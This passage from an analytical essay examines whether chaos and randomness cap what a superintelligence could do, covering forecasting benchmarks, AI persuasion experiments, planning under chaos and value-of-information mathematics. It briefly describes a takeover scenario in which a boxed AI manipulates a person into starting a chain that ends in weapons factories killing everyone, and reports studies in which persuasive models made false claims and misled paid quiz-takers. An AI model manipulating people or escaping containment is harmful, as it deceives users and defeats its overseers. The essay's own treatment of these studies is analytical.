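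Some features of the weather change slowly enough to remain predictable for longer. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only these features and ignore fine detail. It beat the European centre's physics-based forecasts on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This does not contradict the two-week limit, because the model doesn't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon.

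### Brains and people

Heninger and Johnson think chaos also limits predictions of human behaviour. Individual neurons and small networks of them behave chaotically in some conditions but not others. According to AI Impacts, when they are chaotic, errors typically grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second. It concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second.

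The horizon formula gives a slightly longer time, about 7 seconds if errors grow by a factor of e every half second and the copy's initial error is a millionth of the largest tolerable one. But a horizon of seven seconds instead of one doesn't help someone who wants to simulate a person's decisions next week.

Heninger and Johnson draw two main conclusions. First, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not run a copy of someone, try out a thousand sentences and pick the one that works. Second, emulating a whole brain on a computer might be extremely difficult or impossible. An emulation has to ignore detail below some scale, such as the inside of each neuron, and this works only if the detail averages out. If chaos amplifies differences between single proteins until they affect behaviour, the emulation has to include the proteins too. They suggested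 that this difficulty should make people less confident that human-level AI is close. That inference is now much weaker, because AI systems have acquired many human skills without emulating a brain.

They also concede that even when nobody can predict what a chaotic system will do next, its statistics may be easy to predict, and a superintelligence could be better at predicting them than people are. Nobody can forecast the weather in Madrid on a particular day three years from now, but July will almost certainly be hotter than January. But in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and others can settle into one of several patterns depending on how they started.

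AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable in practice. Some parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and people can often guess what someone will do by imagining themselves in the same position. AI Impacts argues that such rules of thumb may be the best anyone can do to predict behaviour more than a second or so ahead, just as climate records predict the weather a month ahead better than a detailed simulation does.

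This concession weakens the conclusion about manipulation. A supermarket doesn't need to model anyone's neurons to predict how much milk it will sell on Friday. Similarly, a fraudster can send the same message to a million people, or watch how one person reacts and adjust. Chaos probably prevents precise control of a particular person over months, but whether AI can persuade people more effectively than humans can is a separate question that experiments will have to settle.

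### Do long horizons favour the less intelligent?

Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help most with medium-range predictions, because very easy predictions don't need it and no one can make very distant ones accurately. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

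The cited Swedish data are men's scores on cognitive tests for entry to the army. The scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
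| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. The chief executives of large firms score only 0.85 standard deviations above average. These firms pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn, so they could presumably attract cleverer people.

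The table is weaker evidence than it first appears. The chief executives of large firms score almost the same as lawyers and political scientists. Among chief executives, the average rises steadily with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7. If running a larger company involves longer-range decisions, this is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The pattern could have other causes, such as larger firms having more candidates to choose from. Medical schools also select students for their grades, which would raise doctors' scores whatever the job requires. The averages reflect who gets each job, so they don't measure how much better a more intelligent person would do it.

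AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman are probably wrong to conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap between people with such tools and a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the gap is close to zero.

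It also points out that a time horizon should take account of how chaotic the system is. A reader's comment under Barak and Edelman's essay gives an example. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, and Grigori Perelman completed the proof about two decades later. The project was very long, but chaos did not make any of its steps unpredictable. A long project can therefore reward intelligence heavily if its difficulty lies in the reasoning.

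### Planning without long forecasts

If chaos prevented a superintelligence from planning much better than a person, the same reasoning would seem to show that people cannot plan much better than chimpanzees. Both live in the same chaotic world, yet only people have been to the Moon. To avoid this conclusion, one has to assume that people have already found nearly all the regularities a planner could use, which chaos theory does not support. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

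A planner can also avoid chaos. As Heninger explains, professional pinball players typically catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. This avoids the dozen bounces they would otherwise have to predict. Similarly, engineers build a bridge to withstand any wind it is likely to meet instead of forecasting each day's wind.

Sometimes it is possible to remove the instability itself. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, since any small tilt grows exponentially. But it will stay upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a weight on a light rod of length l, with a pivot that moves a distance a above and below its middle position, the condition is

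a²ω² > 2gl

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second. If the rod is 10 cm long and the pivot moves 5 mm each way, about 45 vibrations a second are enough. The same trick works, at a higher frequency, for a double pendulum, whose free motion is a standard example of chaos. The motor that drives the pivot needs no information about where the pendulum is. Someone who understands the physics can therefore control the system without forecasting its path at all.

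More often, a planner watches what happens and makes corrections. Suppose again that errors double every day and that the initial error is 1% of the largest tolerable one. Keeping the error tolerable for 30 days without corrections would require measurements millions of times more precise. But a planner who measures the system every six days and pushes it back on course can keep it there indefinitely with existing instruments, provided that the pushes are strong and accurate enough. The plan can be any length as long as the time between corrections is shorter than the horizon. The Apollo spacecraft reached the Moon this way, with small course corrections during the flight.

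Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because it amplifies deliberate nudges as well as errors. If errors double every day, a nudge that moves the system a thousandth of the desired distance will grow to the full distance in about ten days. But the planner can't tell which direction to push without knowing the system's state to within an error smaller than the nudge.

Intelligence and speed both help with this kind of control. A machine that measures more often can manage systems with shorter prediction horizons, and one that understands a system better needs fewer and smaller corrections. Neither advantage requires the machine to predict further ahead than a person can.

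Correction also has limits. It maintains control only while the planner has access to the system. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to steer the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their actions daily. Others, such as rival firms or governments, may be correcting in the opposite direction. Some decisions, such as starting a war, allow only one attempt and are very hard to reverse.

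Chaos is therefore a strong objection to stories in which a superintelligence plans a long chain of events in advance. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that build weapons to kill everyone. The AI would have to foresee every link from inside the box, and no amount of intelligence would make that possible. An AI with a continuing connection to the outside world would not need such a plan, because it could take one step, see what happened, and choose the next.

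## Are people already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict, but people may or may not be close to that limit already. The argument that randomness implies a slow takeoff works only if they are very close. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that in many areas they are. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. At other tasks, they wrote, much of the error comes from randomness in the events themselves, and people already perform almost as well as possible.

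They then predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Testable predictions like these are rare in this debate.

### The floor under a forecaster's score

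Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance p, and a forecaster gives it probability q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is the forecaster's own error, and enough skill would reduce it to zero. The term p(1 − p) remains even for someone who knows the true chance. If every event on a list has a chance of either 90% or 10%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.09 on average. If every chance is 50%, they average 0.25, which anyone could match by answering 50% to every question. The formula splits the score the way a language model's loss splits into entropy and divergence, but with squares in place of logarithms.

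For real questions, nobody knows the true probability, p. An election happens once, and the record shows only who won, so we can't tell from a forecaster's score alone how much of it comes from randomness.

ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, reports an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for question difficulty. The economist Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that an infallible oracle would score 100 and someone who always said 50% would score 50. The typical *superforecaster*, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scores 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. If the true chances were all 90% or 10%, the best possible index would be 70, and superforecasters would be close to that limit. If they were all 98% or 2%, the best possible index would be 86, and superforecasters would have a lot of room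 to improve. Harford notes that ordinary people and ordinary language models are much closer to random guessing than to perfection. That is true on this scale, but if the events are random enough, no forecaster could do much better than guessing.

A forecaster's score, like a language model's loss, gives an upper bound on the floor on error but no lower bound. In an artificial world, however, researchers can measure the true chances. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv. The researchers can replay a saved game many times from the same position. If an outcome follows in 700 of 1,000 replays, its chance from that position is about 70%, and a forecaster who said 70% could hardly have done better. The institute aims to study how well AI predicts the effects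 of particular choices, but the same method would measure the floor.

### Predicting individual lives

The largest attempt to find a limit on predicting people's lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It drew on a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child. Research teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They used these to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest to score the predictions.

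They scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. To see how little 0.05 is, suppose that 6% of families are evicted. Giving every family a 6% chance yields a Brier score of 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 lowers that to 0.054. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, three of them about the mother.

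The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were much closer to one another than to what happened. One would expect this if the data contained nothing more that could improve the predictions. But the teams had only about 2,000 families from which to learn how 13,000 variables matter, so some of the error could have come from too little training data. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that both problems contributed to the error, and that the survey had missed some of what shaped the children's lives.

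Those missing facts are random only to someone who has just the survey, and a teacher or an aunt might know many of them. The challenge is good evidence that the ceiling for a given set of observations can be very low, even when the set is large. It provides little evidence about whether people are near the ceiling, because it compared statistical models only with each other, not with people who knew the families.

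### ForecastBench, from a clear gap to parity

ForecastBench compares AI with people directly. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where many people bet on events or estimate how likely they are.

In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches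 for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In October, Harford put the best specialized systems at 68.8 on the index, against 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people.

The institute tested whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two were equally accurate. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

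The comparison also has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since then. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable as time passes. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

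Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, raised further objections. Its *Not So Fast* argues that some market questions mostly require looking up data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers can make several attempts.

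Another feature of the test favours people. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the human score is the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so a single model is being compared with a group. That was a fair complaint about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi, which also combines several models.

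### Does anyone beat the market?

ForecastBench shows its participants the market price for each market question, so a system could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) worked out how much the participants had added to those prices.

Dominus compared each participant's Brier score with the market's on the same questions and estimated how much of the difference could be luck. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, since with that many tests a few entries will look good by chance.

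Two entries came close. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Considered alone, each result would be significant, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that considering them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This seems right, but if so, the evidence that AI can beat the market is about as good as the evidence that superforecasters can. Neither is strong, and the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

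The comparison is harsher than it sounds because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompt. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. News during those ten days had removed some of the uncertainty, so at least that part of the older price's error did not come from permanent randomness.

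Ordinary models got most of their apparent skill on these questions from the crowd. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index without the market price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

These scores are also hard to compare over time. Although their forecasts had not changed, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions used to set the scale had become harder.

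Narayanan and Kapoor could take the market results as support, since a market price is mostly the combined judgement of people. But the 442 entries that did worse than the price contained avoidable errors, because copying the price would have improved their scores, so their failure doesn't show that the price was near the lowest possible error. The best case for a low ceiling comes from markets where any improvement in forecasting earns a lot of money. Harford reports that AI systems matched the market at forecasting interest rate decisions.

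### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run the cleanest comparison, because people and AI answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes its early 2026 tournament, in which ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using 198 other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

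For a question that resolves yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. Both teams face the same randomness, so the floor cancels out. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the scores don't measure how far either team is from the best possible forecast. The last column of the table converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to what actually happened.

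| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In Q2 2025 the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −28.63 to −11.41, so the professionals were clearly better. In spring 2026 it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was also far from significant (p = 0.935).

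Individually, the best people still did better than the best bots. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. But in the spring they had the advantage of three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts, while each question was open to the bots for only an hour and a half.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). On 20 August, a bot was in first place and AI held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI then won a seasonal Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some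 of the best human forecasters*, 2026). With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who comes first, so the win is weaker evidence than the five places in the top ten.

None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction yet. It was about teams of trained people forecasting geopolitics. The professional team has never lost to the bots, and geopolitics is only one of many subjects in these tournaments.

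But equal scores don't mean that both sides have reached the limit. If two forecasters give probabilities q₁ and q₂, the Brier score of their average is the mean of their two scores minus (q₁ − q₂)²/4. Two equally good forecasters who differ by 20 percentage points on every question would therefore improve their score by 0.01 by averaging their forecasts. So if equally good forecasters often disagree, neither has reached the limit. In the spring tournament, a team of the top two bots did better than the top bot alone, which suggests that the best bot had not reached its limit. Comparing the bot team's forecasts with the professionals' in this way would be an easy and useful test.

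### Whether AI stops at the human level

Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote in July 2026 that he had spent longer thinking about this prediction than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He proposed forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving far beyond that level, we should expect the same of other skills. He expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two, by the summer of 2028.

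So far, AI has reached roughly the human level, and nobody can tell whether it is leveling off. The bots' score rose from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.784). A tournament of this size could easily miss a real lead. Judging by the spread of the spring results, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead would require about 650 shared questions, and Metaculus used 99.

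If AI clearly outperformed the best teams, people could not have been at the limit. A plateau would be harder to interpret because it could have several explanations. AI systems might rely on market prices and published human forecasts, which would keep them near the human level for reasons unrelated to randomness. The human level is also moving, since top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, according to de Neufville. And if the floor on error is high, a perfect forecaster might beat professionals by a margin that is statistically clear but too small for Narayanan and Kapoor to call meaningful.

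Forecasts of AI progress give some evidence that the best human forecasters are not at the limit. Alexander wrote in November that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In one of his examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. A single surprise would prove little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But random errors should include overestimates too, so underestimating progress year after year suggests an error that a better forecaster could have corrected.

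AI forecasters also have obvious weaknesses. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these. Nobody has suggested that randomness limits machines more than people on such questions, so AI should be able to reach at least the human level.

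### What research on expertise suggests

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political predictions from experts and checking which came true. His 2005 book reported that the experts were barely more accurate than chance. Ten years later, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described superforecasters, who were skilled at prediction. The world had not become less random in the meantime, so the earlier experts had been well short of the limit, even though their results could reasonably have suggested that politics was too random to predict. Superforecasters could also be well short of the limit now.

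Sotala expects AI to improve substantially on human experts because it could keep track of many more factors and learn from far more cases. Research on expertise suggests that experts rely mainly on recognizing patterns learned through long practice and on mentally simulating what might happen next. Human biology restricts both abilities. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other people who make decisions under pressure, found that mental simulations rarely have more than about three moving parts or six steps. A person can also gather only one lifetime of experience.

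These restrictions show that people could be missing something, but not how much finding it would help. Kahneman and Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only where the environment is regular enough and gives them good feedback. Politics often lacks both, so an AI with a thousand lifetimes of experience might have little more to learn from it than a person does. Simulating thirty factors instead of three would not help much either if nobody knows how the factors interact.

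De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, has a more practical explanation of what AI adds. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. In both cases the system observed more, which lowers the floor itself and requires no unusual insight. He also says that the systems still can't read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident. Both problems look fixable, so he doubts that AI forecasters are close to their ceiling.

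### Persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier floor. Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, expose some of them to an argument, and ask again. The effect is the average change compared with a control group.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested short messages by 24 language models on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Nearly all of the advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did both almost every time, so persuasiveness seemed to be near a ceiling.

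A larger project soon showed that the ceiling applied only to short messages from models without special training. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 40% more than a written message from the same model. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to the change in opinion, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5. Returns diminished steeply, but there was no sign of a maximum.

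Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and prompting it to use more facts and evidence made it up to 27% more persuasive. Combining the most effective methods moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Between a third and a half of the change remained a month later. The more persuasive models also made more false claims.

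Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This weakens the claim that chaos in the brain protects people from manipulation, because the models did not need to predict anyone's thoughts in detail. They persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of relevant information, some of it wrong.

The comparison with people is less complete. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues found that messages by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those by professional persuaders, and more persuasive on some issues (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues*, 2025). Professional persuaders are the kind of trained opponent Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but the experiment used single messages from a model that is now very old.

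Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion against people's own interest in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the AI's suggestion 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9%. When arguing for wrong answers, the AI lowered participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human by about 8.

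That is nearly twice the effect, and it left the participants worse off. But the human persuaders were ordinary members of an online panel, so the result does not contradict the prediction about trained people. People also lose very little by giving a wrong answer in a quiz. They might resist much harder if someone tried to persuade them to hand over their savings, and researchers can't ethically run that experiment.

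Attitudes towards politicians seem harder to shift in some places than in others. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI argue for a candidate shortly before national elections. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard most of the arguments about two very familiar candidates. If so, the limit on how much new information can persuade people depends on what they already know.

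Outside an experiment, an AI also has to get people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once voters were exposed to them. It estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but that traditional methods were still much easier to use on a large scale. Most people don't want a long conversation about politics, which would limit even an AI that argued far better than any person.

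## How much better decisions can get when outcomes stay uncertain

Forecasting scores measure how accurate a prediction is, not how useful it is. A slightly more accurate forecast may not change anyone's decisions, or it may be very valuable. So even if people's predictions were nearly as good as possible, their results could still have a lot of room to improve.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected payoff of an agent that sees a signal before it acts, minus the expected payoff of the same agent acting without the signal. If u(a, Y) is the payoff from action a when the outcome is Y, and X is the signal, then

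value of X = E[maxₐ E[u(a, Y) | X]] − maxₐ E[u(a, Y)]

Here E stands for an average over everything that might happen, and maxₐ for choosing the best action.

Suppose someone is organizing a concert for a day with a 30% chance of rain. An outdoor concert is worth 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor concert is worth 0.6 either way. Without a forecast, the organizer should choose outdoors, for an expected payoff of 0.7. With a perfect forecast, they could move indoors only when rain was coming, which would raise the expected payoff by 0.18, to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) defines this improvement as the value of perfect information. No forecaster, however intelligent, could raise this organizer's expected payoff by more than that.

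A less accurate forecast may be worth nothing. Outdoors is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is below 40%. A forecast that always gives either 20% or 35% provides information about the weather, but the organizer will choose outdoors every time. A forecast's value is never negative, because an agent can ignore a signal, as Tuisov (2026) notes in *Search as Computation Allocation*.

A tent that made the concert worth 0.95 in any weather would help the organizer more than a perfect forecast would. A limit on prediction therefore limits the payoff only for a given set of actions, and a more intelligent agent may think of new actions.

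The amount of information in a signal is a poor guide to its value. Tuisov proves this with a construction that works like two coins. One is fair, and a wrong guess about it costs a cent. The other lands heads 90% of the time, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Learning the fair coin's result in advance provides 1 bit and saves half a cent on average, while learning the biased coin's result provides 0.47 bits and saves ten cents. With more extreme stakes, the ratio between the two savings can be arbitrarily large.

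### The most a signal can be worth

There is a limit in one direction, however. If payoffs always lie between 0 and 1, a signal that carries I nats of information about the outcome can raise the expected payoff by at most √(I/2). Tuisov's proof has three steps:

1. The signal changes the agent's probabilities. The total variation distance between the old and new probabilities is the largest change in the probability of any event. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected payoff of the best action can't change by more than this distance.
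2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, limits the distance to √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones.
3. The average of D over all the signals that might arrive is I. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average gain is at most √(I/2).

The table applies the bound to someone who guesses fair coin flips and scores 1 point for each correct guess. Without a signal, they average 0.5 points per flip.

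| How often the signal is right | Information (nats) | Bound on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.1308 | 0.256 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.6931 | 0.589 | 0.50 |

For weak signals the bound is almost exact. A signal that is right 60% of the time carries only 3% of the information in the flip, but provides a fifth of the gain from perfect foresight. Because the bound grows with the square root of the information, a signal with a hundredth as much information can still provide a tenth as much gain. So decisions can still improve substantially when only a few hundredths of a nat remain to be learned.

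The bound also scales with the stakes. If payoffs range from nothing to $1 billion, 0.02 nats could be worth up to $100 million.

A more intelligent agent may have no new signal but make better use of the old one. Its advantage then comes from a smaller divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. A similar argument shows that removing a divergence of D nats can raise the expected payoff by at most √(2D). Suppose a coin lands heads 44% of the time, and someone believes that heads is very slightly more likely than tails. Their probabilities are only about 0.007 nats from the truth, but they call heads and are right 44% of the time instead of 56%. This difference of 0.12 is almost exactly the maximum the bound allows. A predictor can therefore have close to the lowest possible prediction loss and still make clearly worse decisions than a perfect one, if many of its decisions are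 close calls.

### Information and control

A related limit applies to steering a system. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, while a closed-loop controller measures it first. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that

entropy removed ≤ most that open-loop control can remove + I

where I is the information that the measurement provides about the system's state. Each bit that a controller gathers lets it remove at most one extra bit of disorder.

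For example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce the uncertainty. One that looks first can always make sure the switch ends up off, so it gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. But if the controller had a reset button that turned the switch off from either position, it wouldn't need to look. As with the concert tent, a powerful enough action can replace information.

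A chaotic system keeps producing new uncertainty. If errors double each day whatever the controller does, it must gather at least one bit of information a day to keep its uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd derived this kind of requirement for the logistic map, a standard chaotic equation. Even a cheap thermometer provides more than one bit a day. But the requirement becomes hard to meet when a system is unstable in a great many ways at once, as the atmosphere presumably is, because the controller needs separate information about each instability.

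*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how well a cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules.

An agent can't use one bit of measurement to remove two extra bits of entropy, however well it reasons. The theorem limits how precisely an agent can control a system, but it doesn't determine how much precision a goal requires or what the payoff is. For example, a pilot who reliably steers ships onto the same rock removes as much entropy as one who reliably brings them into harbour.

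### A small edge, repeated

An agent that makes many decisions and reinvests its gains can turn a small advantage into a very large one. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) calculates how fast this happens for a hypothetical gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire about games between evenly matched teams. The gambler bets at even money, and each tip is right with probability p.

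Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f of their current wealth on every game. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run, the number of doublings per bet is

G = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 2p − 1, and its value is then

G = 1 − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Before the tip, each game has 1 bit of uncertainty, and afterwards it has H(p). The growth rate therefore equals the information in the tip, and the gambler's wealth doubles once for every bit received.

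| How often the tips are right | Best stake | Doublings per bet | Typical wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | 1.2 times the start |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | About 150 times |
| 60% | 20% | 0.0290 | Over 500 million times |

Suppose the best people are right 55% of the time and the best possible predictor is right 60% of the time. The difference on a single bet is only five percentage points, but after 1,000 bets the best possible predictor would typically be more than three million times richer. For small edges, the growth rate of wealth rises with the square of the edge, because a better bettor earns more on each dollar and can afford to stake more dollars.

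These are typical results. Even with tips that are right 55% of the time, about 6% of gamblers would have less money after 1,000 bets than they started with. Staking everything on each bet would give the highest average wealth, but as Kelly pointed out, the gambler would be certain to go broke eventually.

Accurate probabilities also become valuable when the gambler can choose how much to stake, unlike in the fixed-stake bets on the 90/10 coin. Suppose the tips are right 55% of the time but the gambler believes they are right 60% of the time. The gambler will stake 20% of their money on each bet instead of 10%, and after 1,000 bets will typically have about 13% less than they started with. A gambler who correctly estimated 55% and staked 10% would typically have about 150 times their starting money.

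The same mathematics applies to populations that reproduce. *The fitness value of information* considers organisms that adjust to a cue about their environment. Whatever the payoffs are, even a cue that identifies the environment perfectly can raise the population's growth rate by at most the information it carries. If there are two equally likely environments, the cue can at most double the growth factor per generation.

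### What stops the growth

Kelly stated that his theory requires a gambler who can reinvest profits and choose how much to bet. His calculation also assumes that the games are independent and the odds stay fixed. Real opportunities often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

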